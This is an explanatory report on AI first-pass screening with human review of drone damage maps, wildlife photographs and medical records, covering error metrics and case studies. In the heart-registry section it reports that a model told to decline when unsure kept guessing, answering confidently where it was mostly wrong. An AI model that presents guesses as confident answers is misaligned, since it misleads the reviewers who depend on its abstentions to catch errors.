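# AI First-Pass Analysis of Drone Imagery, Medical Records and Legal Documents with Human Review

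## How a first-pass workflow is put together

In a first-pass workflow, an AI system goes through a large body of material before any human expert looks at it. The AI flags items that appear to be what the experts are looking for or that need their attention. The experts then review the flagged items, a sample, or both. Emergency managers use this workflow to sort drone photographs after a storm, hospitals and medical researchers use it to extract facts from patient records, and lawyers use it to find the documents they must give to the other side in a case.

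Experts in these fields receive more material than they can review. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day. The teams often had to physically carry the files to decision-makers, who then looked at them a day or more after the flight. At a large American health system, one emergency patient in five arrives with a chart of more than 200,000 words, about the length of *Moby Dick*, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Call me Dr. Ishmael*. In Britain, the average fraud case involves over 4 million documents, according to the Home Office announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* (July 2026). A reader who spent one minute on each document and worked 1,800 hours a year would need 37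 years to get through them.

The realistic alternative to a first pass is usually a careful human reading of a small part of the material, rather than all of it. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 1,000 patients in which four trained reviewers took six months to check a short list of measurements for 100 of them, leaving the other 900 charts unread. In the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the government agreed to amend its code of practice for criminal cases so that officers would not be expected to read every item by hand in every case.

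### From the pile to a checked result

Whoever sets up the workflow must first decide what counts as one item. In Manzini and colleagues' drone system, an item is a building. Their model gives every pixel a damage level, then software lays an existing outline of each building over the image and tallies the pixel labels inside it to produce one label for the building. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a heart registry, a database to which hospitals report standard facts about each patient. There, an item is one registry question about one patient. The 232 questions and 25 patients produced 4,214 items, because not every question applies to every patient. Lawyers mostly treat a single document, such as an email, as one item.

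The choice of unit determines some of the later errors. If a building's outline is a few metres off, the software counts pixels from the garden as part of the building. An AI that classifies emails one at a time can miss a meaning that is clear only from reading two of them together.

Next, people tell the AI what to look for, using examples or instructions. For the drone model, 130 annotators labelled 21,716 buildings on a standard damage scale. The researchers trained the model on most of those labels and held back others to test it. Large language models can work from written criteria. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), a guide to legal practice, describes the procedure. (Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software.) Subject experts write the criteria, try them on a small and varied set of documents,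 compare the AI's labels and stated reasons with their own, and revise the criteria. They then test the result on a random sample of around 1,000 documents before running the AI on the whole collection. A badly worded instruction is much easier to fix at this stage than after a full run.

The AI then makes its first pass, in which it labels, extracts from or summarises the material. A well-designed system also lets the AI abstain, so that the question can go to a person. Matheson and colleagues told their model to answer when confident and otherwise to decline. Where a question had a fixed list of permitted answers, the model had to pick one or abstain.

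The routing rule determines what else goes to a person. Candidates include flagged items and items on which the AI reports low confidence. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study on reading the written plans of clinical trials, two experts split the 40 extracted items with the lowest confidence scores, and both also checked 24 items drawn at random from the rest. The random sample is there to catch errors that the AI made confidently, which would not appear among the low-confidence items. Some workflows add a second AI stage before human review. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), a cheaper pass screens out low-priority web pages, and a more thorough one examines those that remain. The items that the first pass sets aside as not needing review form the discard pile.

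The expert who receives an item can usually verify, modify or reject it. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a typical screen, which shows a value the AI has extracted from a scientific paper next to the passage it came from. If the reviewer modifies the value, the software marks the entry as "Revised" so that developers can study the error. None of these three actions adds a value that the AI missed.

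To find relevant items the AI missed, someone has to check items it did not flag. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing a random sample from the entire collection at the end, including the discard pile. The sample also gives an estimate of elusion, the share of the discard pile that was relevant. Qualified reviewers first judge the sample without seeing the AI's labels. They then review the disagreements with the labels visible and log any judgments they change.

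Evaluators count the AI's errors against a reference standard, a set of human judgements that can also be wrong. Matheson and colleagues had two certified record abstractors answer every question independently, before either saw any AI output, and then settle their differences by discussion. Legal studies often use a less rigorous standard. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, examine a case in which the standard was one expert's reading of 1,000 documents. They caution that recall and precision measured this way describe agreement with that expert.

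### Labels, totals and summaries

A label on a single item is the easiest output to check, because the expert can open the photograph or email and see whether the label fits. On a yes-or-no question, the AI can either miss an item the expert is looking for or raise a false alarm by flagging an irrelevant one. With more than two classes, it can also confuse one class with another, for example by labeling a wrecked house as lightly damaged. An extracted fact, such as a date or a drug, is much like a label, though finding the right passage to check it against may take longer.

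Errors affect a total differently from individual labels, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the AI overlooks 50 damaged houses and marks 50 sound ones as damaged, its count of damaged houses is exactly right even though 100 labels are wrong. But even a tiny error rate can ruin a count if all the errors are in the same direction. An official deciding how many tents to send can rely on a correct count despite the wrong labels, but those labels still matter to a family whose house is on the wrong list. The German website audit therefore uses aggregate AI results only to describe workload and patterns, and requires a recorded human adjudication before any public claim about a particular page or insurer.

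A written summary has no single right answer to compare it with. It may contain one false statement among twenty true ones, present a suspicion as a diagnosis, or leave out the one fact that mattered. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) checks clinical text by splitting it into separate claims and comparing each with a reference summary by the clinician who treated the patient. Each claim is labelled supported, contradicted or not addressed. Certainty counts as part of the claim, so "the patient has pneumonia" is contradicted if the clinician wrote only that pneumonia was possible. A plausible claim with no basis in the reference is labelled "not addressed".

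That procedure starts from the claims in the text under test, so it cannot detect an omission. To find one, the checker has to start from the record and see whether the summary covers it, which means reading much of the material the summary was supposed to spare people from reading. When the AI assigns labels, a reviewer can at least open a random item from the discard pile, but sentences missing from a summary cannot be sampled this way.

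### Counting the errors

If 100 of 10,000 drone images show the target, such as a damaged roof, the prevalence is 1%. Prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is the share of all items that are real targets. If the AI flags 90 of those 100 images, it misses 10, and its recall, the share of targets it finds, is 90%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 images, it raises 495 false alarms.

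The experts therefore receive 585 flagged images, of which 90 show a damaged roof. Precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, is 90 divided by 585, or about 15%. An expert opens an average of 6.5 images for each one that shows damage. Most flags are wrong because the 5% false alarm rate applies to the very large group of images without damage, while the 90% detection rate applies to the very small group with it. People who hear "5% false alarms" tend to assume that most flags are correct.

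With *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of other items wrongly flagged, precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same AI, with *r* at 90% and *f* at 5%, looks like three different products depending on the material:

| Images with the target, out of 10,000 | True flags | False alarms | Precision | Images opened per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 57 |
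| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 1.5 |

A precision figure from a test set with many targets is therefore a poor guide to a collection with few. Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. In the main example, the AI labels 9,495 of the 10,000 images correctly, or about 95%, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

Some studies combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 0.26. F1 gives the two equal weight, but they are rarely equally important in real tasks. A search team would open many empty photographs to avoid missing one survivor, whereas a company might object strongly to handing its opponent hundreds of irrelevant files.

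Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they confirm only 80% of the true flags and wrongly dismiss the rest. Of the 90 roofs that the AI found, 72 remain. End-to-end recall, the share of sought items that the AI flags and the reviewers confirm, is 90% times 80%, or 72%. Of the 28 roofs lost, the AI missed 10 and the reviewers dismissed 18. Reviewers can also accept false alarms, for instance because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

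### Who has the last word

Workflows differ most in what happens after the AI flags an item. Cormack and Grossman call a process filtered if human reviewers make the final decision on each document the tool identifies, and unfiltered if the tool's labels are kept. The terms come from legal review, but the distinction also applies to drone imagery and medical records.

Filtering is common where each item has consequences for someone. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, a language model extracts facts from patients' charts and people verify them before they enter the research database. Manzini and colleagues manually inspected every output of their drone model before emergency managers received it. This was feasible with 415 buildings across two hurricanes, and it could also catch damage the model had missed, because the inspection included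 buildings the model had classified as undamaged. In ordinary filtering, reviewers see only the items the AI flagged and can't add any it missed, so end-to-end recall can't exceed the AI's recall.

In an unfiltered process, people check samples to learn how often the AI is right. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in clinical notes drafted by AI scribes, programs that write up a consultation for the doctor. AI models both found and verified the errors, and clinicians judged two samples of the findings, one of 21 and one of 12. Checking a sample gives an estimate of the AI's overall error rate, though only a rough one when the sample is this small, and leaves nearly all the individual errors uncorrected. If the rate is too high, people rewrite the criteria or change the cut-off and run the AI again.

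From the 10,000 images, the unfiltered process returns 585, of which 90 show damaged roofs. The filtered process returns 72, all of which show damaged roofs if the reviewers threw out every false alarm. Neither total is a useful estimate of the number of damaged roofs, which is 100. If one vendor reported the 90% recall and another the 72%, a buyer might conclude that the first had the better AI, although both figures come from the same AI. Cormack and Grossman found this mistake in a law firm's comparison of two products. Junior contract lawyers had filtered the output of only one, so the two recall figures described different tasks.

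Larger collections make the unfiltered design more attractive on cost. The work of filtering rises with the number of flags, while a validation sample can stay about the same size whether it comes from a hundred thousand documents or several million, provided prevalence is similar. In a fraud case with 4 million documents, a 5% false alarm rate alone would send reviewers nearly 200,000 irrelevant documents. Many teams therefore combine the designs. Ahmadia and colleagues describe reviews in which the AI's label is final for most documents, people decide the ones on which the AI is uncertain, and one random sample at the end tests the combined result.

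## Drone imagery: from photographs to labelled maps and counts

Drones take photographs faster than people can look at them. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out objects in the footage first. Emergency managers use a first pass by software to label the damage to each building in drone imagery, and biologists use one to count animals.

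### From flight to damage map

Manzini and colleagues at Texas A&M University built the best-documented disaster system, now called CLARKE. An assessment starts with a drone photographing a neighbourhood from directly above. Mapping software stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic, a single flat image in which every pixel has a latitude and a longitude. A second program uses those coordinates to overlay building outlines from an existing public dataset, such as Microsoft's. The AI therefore doesn't have to work out where one house ends and the next begins, but it can't report on a building that is missing from the dataset.

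The model then gives each pixel one of five labels from the Joint Damage Scale: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, or un-classified. Software combines the pixel labels into one label per building, and a member of the research team inspects the result before delivery.

For Hurricane Debby in August 2024, the team delivered coloured maps, bar charts of the damage counts and files for mapping software. Few people on the ground could use those files. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the emergency operations center had one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded. For Hurricane Helene the following month, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs that listed buildings by street address. Agencies still want different formats. Robin Murphy, who runs the laboratory, told DroneLife (2025) that one agency asks only for the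 spreadsheet and another only for the coloured overlays.

### Testing on disasters the model had not seen

The 21,716 labelled buildings come from 52 orthomosaics of ten disasters: six hurricanes, a wildfire, a tornado outbreak, a volcanic eruption and the collapse of an apartment tower. Manzini and colleagues trained eight models on 17,624 buildings from six of the disasters and tested them on the 4,092 buildings from the other four. Splitting the buildings by disaster is a fairer test than splitting them at random, because in practice the system always faces a new disaster. A random split could also have put neighbouring houses from the same street into both groups, which would have made the test easier.

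The researchers scored the models with macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each of the five damage classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 houses are intact and 10 are destroyed, and a program labels all of them intact. It gets 90% of the labels right, but its F1 is 0.95 for intact houses and zero for destroyed ones, so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

The best of the eight models, an image-labelling network called an Attention U-Net, had a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random labels. The model is therefore much better than chance but still makes many mistakes. The score doesn't mean that it labelled 55% of buildings correctly. Because the score is an average over five classes, it also doesn't show which classes the model confuses. This matters because mistaking a destroyed house for an intact one is a worse error than mistaking minor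 damage for none.

The reference standard is also limited because the annotators, like the model, worked from overhead photographs. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that labels from imagery don't always match assessments on the ground. For example, a flooded house with a sound roof can look undamaged from above.

### What went wrong at Debby and Helene

The researchers ran the model on 222 buildings in Suwannee County, Florida, after Debby and on 193 in Lafayette and Taylor counties after Helene. The computing for all 415 took about 18 minutes, but getting the images to the computer took about a day each time, Manzini and colleagues report. The drone teams had only a satellite link and a mobile network for first responders, and more urgent work took priority over sending images. Someone carried one orthomosaic to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers couldn't run the model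 on it until the field teams had packed up.

The slow connection also led to the model's worst failure. To send the image of Dekle Beach, on the coast of Taylor County, quickly, the field team shrank it to 15 megabytes. Each pixel then covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with less than 2 centimetres in the other image from the same storm. The model had been trained on far sharper images. The researchers inspected its labels for Dekle Beach, judged them invalid and withheld them all. This failure was easy to catch because the whole batch looked wrong, but a map with one wrong label in ten would be harder to catch. The total of 415 buildings includes Dekle Beach, so it probably overstates how many labels emergency managers received during the response.

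When the full-resolution image arrived, the researchers ran the model again, and the new labels differed from the old ones for 82.6% of the buildings. The building outlines were also off by an average of about 30 pixels. The researchers moved the outlines by hand, ran the model with both versions, and got different labels for 39.1% of the buildings. Both percentages seem to come from one small settlement, Dekle Beach, because they match 38 and 18 out of 46, and the team corrected 46 outlines there.

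They are also disagreement rates, not accuracy losses. If two runs give a building different labels, at least one label is wrong, but it need not be the one from the worse image or the shifted outline. The researchers did not compare the two runs with the true damage, so they could not tell how much accuracy the model lost. Manzini and colleagues nonetheless describe the 39.1% in their main paper as a loss of performance. Their test on 4,092 buildings suggests a smaller effect, since the model's macro F1 was 0.554 with corrected outlines and 0.524 with uncorrected ones. The Dekle Beach result does show that the labels can be very unstable. If moving an outline changes the label on two houses in five, a relief worker shouldn't put much trust in the label on any single house there.

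### New evidence from 2026

Florida planned to use CLARKE's building model in the 2026 hurricane season. Only one Atlantic hurricane formed that season, Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, on October 9 (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026). *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed new results. It analyses a May exercise in which drone teams in Florida and Missouri sent in nine orthomosaics showing 320 buildings. By then the researchers had replaced the Attention U-Net for buildings with a newer design, so the 0.554 does not describe the current model.

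The new model had a micro F1 of 0.834. When each building gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the share of all labels that are correct, so about 53 of the 320 buildings had a wrong label. Manzini and colleagues call this acceptable and describe the building model as mature.

The figure is less impressive than it looks because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage; this was an exercise, and no storm had struck. If the other 289 all counted as undamaged, a program that labelled every building "no damage" would have scored about 0.90. The exercise could show whether the model raises false alarms over intact buildings, but not whether it finds destroyed houses, as the researchers acknowledge. The model did raise some false alarms. It labelled a long factory building "un-classified", probably because its training data contained few large commercial buildings, and shadows caused errors on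 other buildings. The researchers used micro F1 because so few of the damage classes appeared.

The system had done poorly on images from the mountains of Pennsylvania after Debby, and the researchers had worried that it would fail outside the flat coasts where it had mostly trained. In the Missouri exercise, they saw no persistent failure and did not have to move any building outlines by hand.

CLARKE also labels roads, but the researchers concluded that its road model was not ready for use. It marked 35.3% of the total road length as damaged, when the researchers put the true figure at about 5%. Even if it had found every damaged stretch, only about one flagged kilometre in seven would have been damaged. On one map it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. The main cause was again misalignment. Where a line from the public road map ran beside the road instead of along its middle, the model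 classified the grass. It also labelled shadows and dark tar surfaces as damage.

Part of the problem is that agencies usually send drones where they expect damage. Every map in the training images therefore showed some damage, whereas several maps in the exercise showed almost none. A model that performs tolerably on a wrecked coastline can produce mostly false alarms a few miles inland, where damage is rare. Emergency managers would have the same problem if they began flying drones over whole counties to locate damage.

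The companies FlyGuys and TerraFort say they completed an AI-supported drone assessment of the Northern Mariana Islands after Super Typhoon Sinlaku in 10 days, instead of the usual one to two months, according to Commercial UAV News. Their figure does not measure the assessment's accuracy.

### What emergency managers want from it

Emergency managers showed less interest in accuracy than Manzini and colleagues expected. The researchers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use the system, and the practitioners asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. They mainly wanted to know whether the output would fit the tools and reports they already used. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 9 expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said maybe and 1 said no.

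In Harvard Kennedy School's *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, Manzini says the researchers had worried about errors and were surprised by how well practitioners tolerated them. In exercises with Florida emergency managers, respondents were open to working with 50% accuracy if the information came within a day. There is a good case for this attitude, because on the first day after a hurricane the alternative to a rough map is often no map, and an official choosing which town to visit first can tolerate many wrong labels on individual houses.

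But a figure of 50% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which buildings were misclassified. A map that marked every destroyed house correctly but overstated the damage to most of the others might be under 50% accurate and still direct rescue teams to the right streets, while a map that showed every house as intact could score far higher. The practitioners' lack of interest in evaluation would be easier to defend if someone else were telling them what share of the destroyed buildings the maps identify (the recall).

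In their paper on the exercise, Manzini and colleagues take a stricter line. They want a data manager with machine-learning skills to give every output a proper examination, "not a casual glance". Emergency managers pick up the maps from a shared folder and usually have no contact with the person who checked them. They expect the maps to be correct and won't notice if the labels are bad. The researchers warn that supplying unchecked labels might count as negligent misrepresentation, for which the developers could be liable.

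This requirement is hard to meet if the model runs beside the drone, which is the obvious way to avoid the slow data transfer. Even at the exercise, with the mobile network intact, uploading an orthomosaic took around an hour, while the model needed three and a half minutes. CLARKE can now produce its labels on an ordinary laptop without a connection in under 10 minutes, according to Manzini and Gottron's *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*. But a machine-learning expert usually can't go with the laptop. By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on the system, Texas A&M (2026) reports, and a handful of researchers can't inspect maps for all of them during a large storm. The researchers hope to build a version that flags images unlike those it was trained on, so that a person knows when to distrust it, which would have been useful at Dekle Beach.

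### Finding deer in 39,798 photographs

Animals in a wildlife survey are much rarer than damaged houses after a hurricane. In August 2019, drones flying 45 metres above the Paraná Delta in Argentina, where the endangered marsh deer lives, took 39,798 photographs. Four scientists and 168 trained volunteers zoomed in on the photographs and scanned each one from left to right and top to bottom. At least two people checked every photograph independently. They found 231 deer, or about one for every 172 photographs.

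In *Efficient Endangered Deer Species Monitoring with UAV Aerial Imagery and Deep Learning*, Roca, Giribet and colleagues (2024) used these photographs to train a detector, a program that marks each animal it finds. The training set had 140 photographs with deer and several hundred without, including some of cows, which people can mistake for deer from the air. The detector processed the whole collection in 3 hours and 43 minutes.

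Its mean average precision on test photographs was 0.950, where a perfect detector scores 1. This measures how precise the detector remains as its confidence cut-off is lowered to find more of the animals. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the detector's mark and the deer's true position was at least 10% of their combined area. This rule is lenient but sensible for a count, which doesn't need the exact outline of each deer.

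However, the test was easier than the full survey because deer appeared in 46 of its 638 photographs (7%), compared with about 0.6% of the full collection. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the photographs without deer, the test would produce six false alarms alongside the 46 real ones. The full survey would produce nearly 400 false alarms alongside 232 photographs with deer, so most of the flags would be wrong. Roca and colleagues also appear to have picked the best confidence cut-off using the test photographs themselves, which makes the result look a little better than it would on new ones.

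There are 232 such photographs because the detector found a deer that the human observers had missed. Two people had checked each photograph, which is a more careful reference standard than most studies can manage. The extra deer is little evidence of how many others the observers missed, because any deer that the detector also missed would go unrecorded.

The detector did not work well on another species. Roca and colleagues tried it on Pampas deer, which are paler and which the drones had photographed at an angle instead of from straight above. It found only some of the deer, and only after the researchers lowered the cut-off from 0.26 to about 0.1. A conservation team surveying a new species will probably need new labelled photographs, and making those requires some of the manual searching that the detector was meant to replace.

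### Why detections are not yet a population

Even a perfect detector would count only the animals visible in the photographs, but biologists want to know how many live in the area. They count the animals in strips of known width and scale up the result, which also scales up any counting errors. The marsh deer flights covered roughly a tenth of the study area, so each deer counted twice would have added about ten to the estimate.

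It is easy to count the same animal twice in drone photographs. Consecutive photographs in the deer survey overlapped by about a third, so the observers had to compare neighbouring pictures to avoid this. A deer could also walk from one strip into the next, so the team kept consecutive routes 500 metres apart and flew them within three hours to make this less likely. Trees hide deer, which leads to undercounting. The team flew in winter, when the poplars and willows have fewer leaves, but a photograph can't show how many animals stayed under cover.

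Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified three-branch deep learning framework for automated detection and counting*, have automated some of these corrections for antelope in South Sudan. Their photographs come from crewed aircraft, though drone surveys have similar problems. Two rods on the aircraft's wing struts mark the edges of the strip in every picture, and only animals between the rods count. The camera takes a picture every two seconds, so a slow plane photographs some ground twice and a very fast one leaves gaps.

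Xu and colleagues trained one model to find the rods, another to find where each picture overlaps the one before, and a third to detect the antelope. Software then drops any animal outside the strip or inside the overlap. The first model found 99.7% of the rods, and the second handled 97.9% of the picture pairs correctly. The antelope detector was weaker, overcounting by an average of 0.44 animals per small image tile, or about 1,300 animals over the 3,047 test tiles. It had the most difficulty with the Bohor reedbuck, an antelope that lives in tall grass. The researchers tested the three models separately, so their results don't measure the error in the final count.

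A detector's mistakes spoil the total count only if they lean towards overcounting or undercounting. Chacón, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Overhead Wildlife Locator (OWL)*, compared several detectors on five sets of aerial photographs and reported the error in the total count and the average error per photograph. Some of their results on drone images are below. OWL-D is the largest of the three detectors they built, OWL-T is a smaller one, and POLO is an older competing detector.

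| Drone photographs | Detector | Animals present | Animals counted | Average error per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock (7 photographs) | POLO | 500 | 496 | 11.1 |
| Livestock (7 photographs) | OWL-D | 500 | 507 | 2.4 |
| Dense sheep (174 photographs) | OWL-D | 5,623 | 4,898 | 4.6 |
| Dense sheep (174 photographs) | OWL-T | 5,623 | 5,559 | 0.8 |

On the livestock photographs, POLO had the more accurate total but was much the worse detector. Its count was off by 11 animals in a typical photograph, but overcounts in some photographs happened to cancel undercounts in others. With only seven photographs, there is little reason to expect the errors to cancel again. On the sheep, OWL-D missed so many tightly packed animals that its total was 12.9% too low, although it was the most accurate detector on the other four sets. A survey team that chose it for its average performance would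 get a poor count of a crowded paddock without any warning.

Chacón and colleagues set each detector's cut-off to the value that worked best on the test photographs, so all these counts make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they would be on new photographs. A trial with Alaska's wildlife agency came closer to real conditions, using a detector trained on 2017 photographs of one caribou herd to analyse 2022 photographs of another. The total over the test images was 3.1% too high. An error this size is tolerable for many purposes, and biologists can correct for a consistent bias if they count a random sample of the photographs by hand.

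### General-purpose models

All these detectors learned from aerial photographs that people had labelled for training. A team without such labels might prefer to give its pictures to a general-purpose model, such as Claude or Gemini, with instructions in plain English. These models are extremely capable, but interpreting images is still one of their weakest skills.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. More than half of the questions included an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects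 in 23%. Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause of error, and they are also common in drone images, for example when sheep huddle together or a deer stands under a poplar.

Longer reasoning helps the models much more with mathematical questions than with visual ones. Kelly and colleagues gave models four versions of each question, four times each, and checked whether every answer was correct. When they cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 points on visual ones. Models also differed widely on the visual questions, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 90% and Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 62%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily.

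These figures don't give an error rate for drone work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause, though a second AI judge attributed nearly the same share to perception. The models also had to work without tools, whereas a drone workflow can cut a large image into tiles and show the model one at a time. An agency that wants to use a general model would have to test it on its own photographs.

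People are not fully reliable at these tasks either. A single person answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-try score of the best models. But people and models tend to fail on different questions. In the larger pool from which the researchers drew the exam, people did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and verbal ones, while the models did the reverse. This supports human review of drone images in particular, provided that the reviewer looks at the photograph and not only at the label.

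## Medical records: extracting facts, screening patients and writing summaries

Language models handle text much better than photographs, and most of a medical record is text. But records can be very long, and the same fact can appear in many notes with different values. In *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) worked with the charts of 100 breast cancer patients at Stanford, which had a median length of more than 3,100 pages.

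### From a question to an answer

A chart of that length is about 2.3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The models in the study could not process that much at once, so software selected passages for them. The software split every document into passages of roughly a paragraph and searched them by exact words, by a ranking of keywords and by meaning. For the date of diagnosis, it searched pathology reports first and clinical notes second. The model then received the best passages, a question and a fixed format for its answer. Processing took between 1 and 11 minutes per patient.

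Stanford Medicine took a different approach with ChatEHR, which it built into its record software. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatEHR loads the whole record, or only the dates and document types the user selects. If the record is too long for the model, the software splits it, processes the pieces in parallel and combines the responses. A poor search therefore can't keep a passage from reaching the model, but this design may do worse when the answer depends on comparing notes in different pieces.

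For the heart registry described earlier, people chose which documents the model would read. Matheson and colleagues first ran a pilot with three patients at another hospital, in which the model looked for every source that might answer each question. Questions about a patient's history had an average of 89 candidate sources, and the model could get an answer from only 42% of them. Experienced abstractors used these results to assign a set of documents to each group of questions, such as laboratory results for questions about blood tests. If the set leaves out the note that contains a fact, the model can't find that fact, and the error looks like a mistake in reading.

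The answer format can make checking easier. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a small study of 26 arthritis patients in which researchers told Microsoft Copilot to return each pain score with the text that supported it, or to answer "Not documented". Of the 78 scores, 72 matched the human reviewers' and the other six were off by one or two points. Copilot also found a score that the reviewers had missed. The work took two or three minutes per patient instead of about 30.

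Duke University's health system has a similar tool called Scout, which gives a citation for every claim in its answers, with a link to the source note. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare fault that Duke's developers found in May 2026. If the component that searched the record failed partway through, Scout could in principle have written an answer with no evidence behind it. The developers moved the check for evidence to just before the final answer. Readers still have to open a citation to see whether the note supports the claim.

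### 4,214 answers about 25 heart patients

Matheson and colleagues' main test used 232 questions from a registry of patients who have had a heart catheter procedure. The two certified abstractors agreed on about 98% of the 4,214 answers before they discussed the rest. The model's answer matched their final answer exactly in 87% of cases and partially in 2%. It was wrong in 9% and declined to answer in 1%.

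Before the test, the abstractors had sorted the questions by how much clinical reasoning each one required. Accuracy fell as the reasoning increased, as the 157 questions with at least 20 answers show:

| What the question asks for | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug was given or an event occurred | 62 | 96% |
| Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 95% |
| Names and other administrative details | 18 | 94% |
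| Laboratory values and measurements | 10 | 90% |
| A clinical interpretation | 22 | 77% |
| The time of an event | 4 | 62% |

The 62% is an average of only four timing questions, and the one on arrival time lowers it considerably. The model gave the right arrival time for 5 of the 25 patients. It averaged 76% on the other three questions, about the same as on the interpretation questions. Arrival times are hard because the triage note, the ambulance handover and the nurse's intake note can each record a different one, and the registry accepts only one.

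The model did worst on the reason for the patient's visit to the catheter laboratory, which it got right for 3 of 25 patients. To answer, it had to combine symptoms, heart tracings and blood tests, then pick a reason from the registry's list. Such a low score suggests that the model kept making the same mistake. If so, a clearer instruction might fix much of the problem. The prompts contained the registry's definition of each question word for word, but no rules based on the model's earlier errors.

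On both of these questions, the model answered for every patient. Although instructed to decline when it was not confident, it declined only 43 of the 4,214 items. The rate rose from 0.2% on drugs and events to 4.9% on timing, far too little given how many timing answers were wrong. If an expert had reviewed only the declined items, nearly 400 wrong answers would have remained in the registry.

The model did abstain well on one question, about planned bypass surgery. It declined to answer for 6 of 24 patients and was right about 17 of the other 18. Matheson and colleagues suggest that models guess because their training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for abstaining.

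### Two averages from the same answers

Matheson and colleagues report an overall accuracy for the model of 89.6% when they pool all the answers, but 84.0% when they average the accuracies of the 232 questions. The two figures differ because some questions apply to every patient and others to only a few. For example, if the model is right for 24 of 25 patients on one question and 2 of 5 on another, its pooled accuracy is 26 out of 30, or 87%. The average for the two questions is only 68%, because each question counts equally.

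The model was less accurate on the registry's rarer questions. It averaged 91.5% on the 157 common questions, so it must have averaged about 68% on the other 75. Each of those 75 had fewer than 20 answers, so the accuracy on any one of them is very uncertain, but accuracy across the group was much lower than the headline figure suggests. The pooled figure is the right one for estimating how many entries a hospital will have to correct. Neither average gives the accuracy on a single question, which a researcher studying one rare complication would need.

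Ambiguity in the hard questions, which would make experts disagree too, can explain only some of the model's errors on them. Matheson and colleagues did not record how often the abstractors agreed on each type of question, but overall they agreed on 98% of answers, which leaves about 84 disagreements. Even if all of these had been on the 26 interpretation and timing questions, the abstractors would still have agreed on about 87% of those answers, while the model was right on about 74%.

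The study covered 25 patients from one hospital, so one wrong answer changes a question's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the more complex questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler ones, and stronger models are now available. Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. Carta's abstractors also produced the reference standard, and the finding that they outperform an unaided model suits the company.

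### Why other studies find models close to experts

Dickerson and colleagues report much better results on the breast cancer charts. Their best model agreed with an oncologist on whether the cancer had returned for 99% of patients, and on the clinical stage for 91%. They also had a second oncologist list every cancer drug each patient had received, to compare the model's disagreements with those between experts. They scored the agreement between two lists by dividing the number of drugs on both by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1.

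The second oncologist's drug lists scored 0.95 when compared with the first's, and the best model's scored 0.91. The gap was wider for grouping the drugs into lines of therapy, the successive treatments a patient goes through, with the second oncologist scoring 0.86 and the model 0.77. Research coordinators, who often do this work in practice, scored 0.70 on drugs and 0.53 on lines of therapy.

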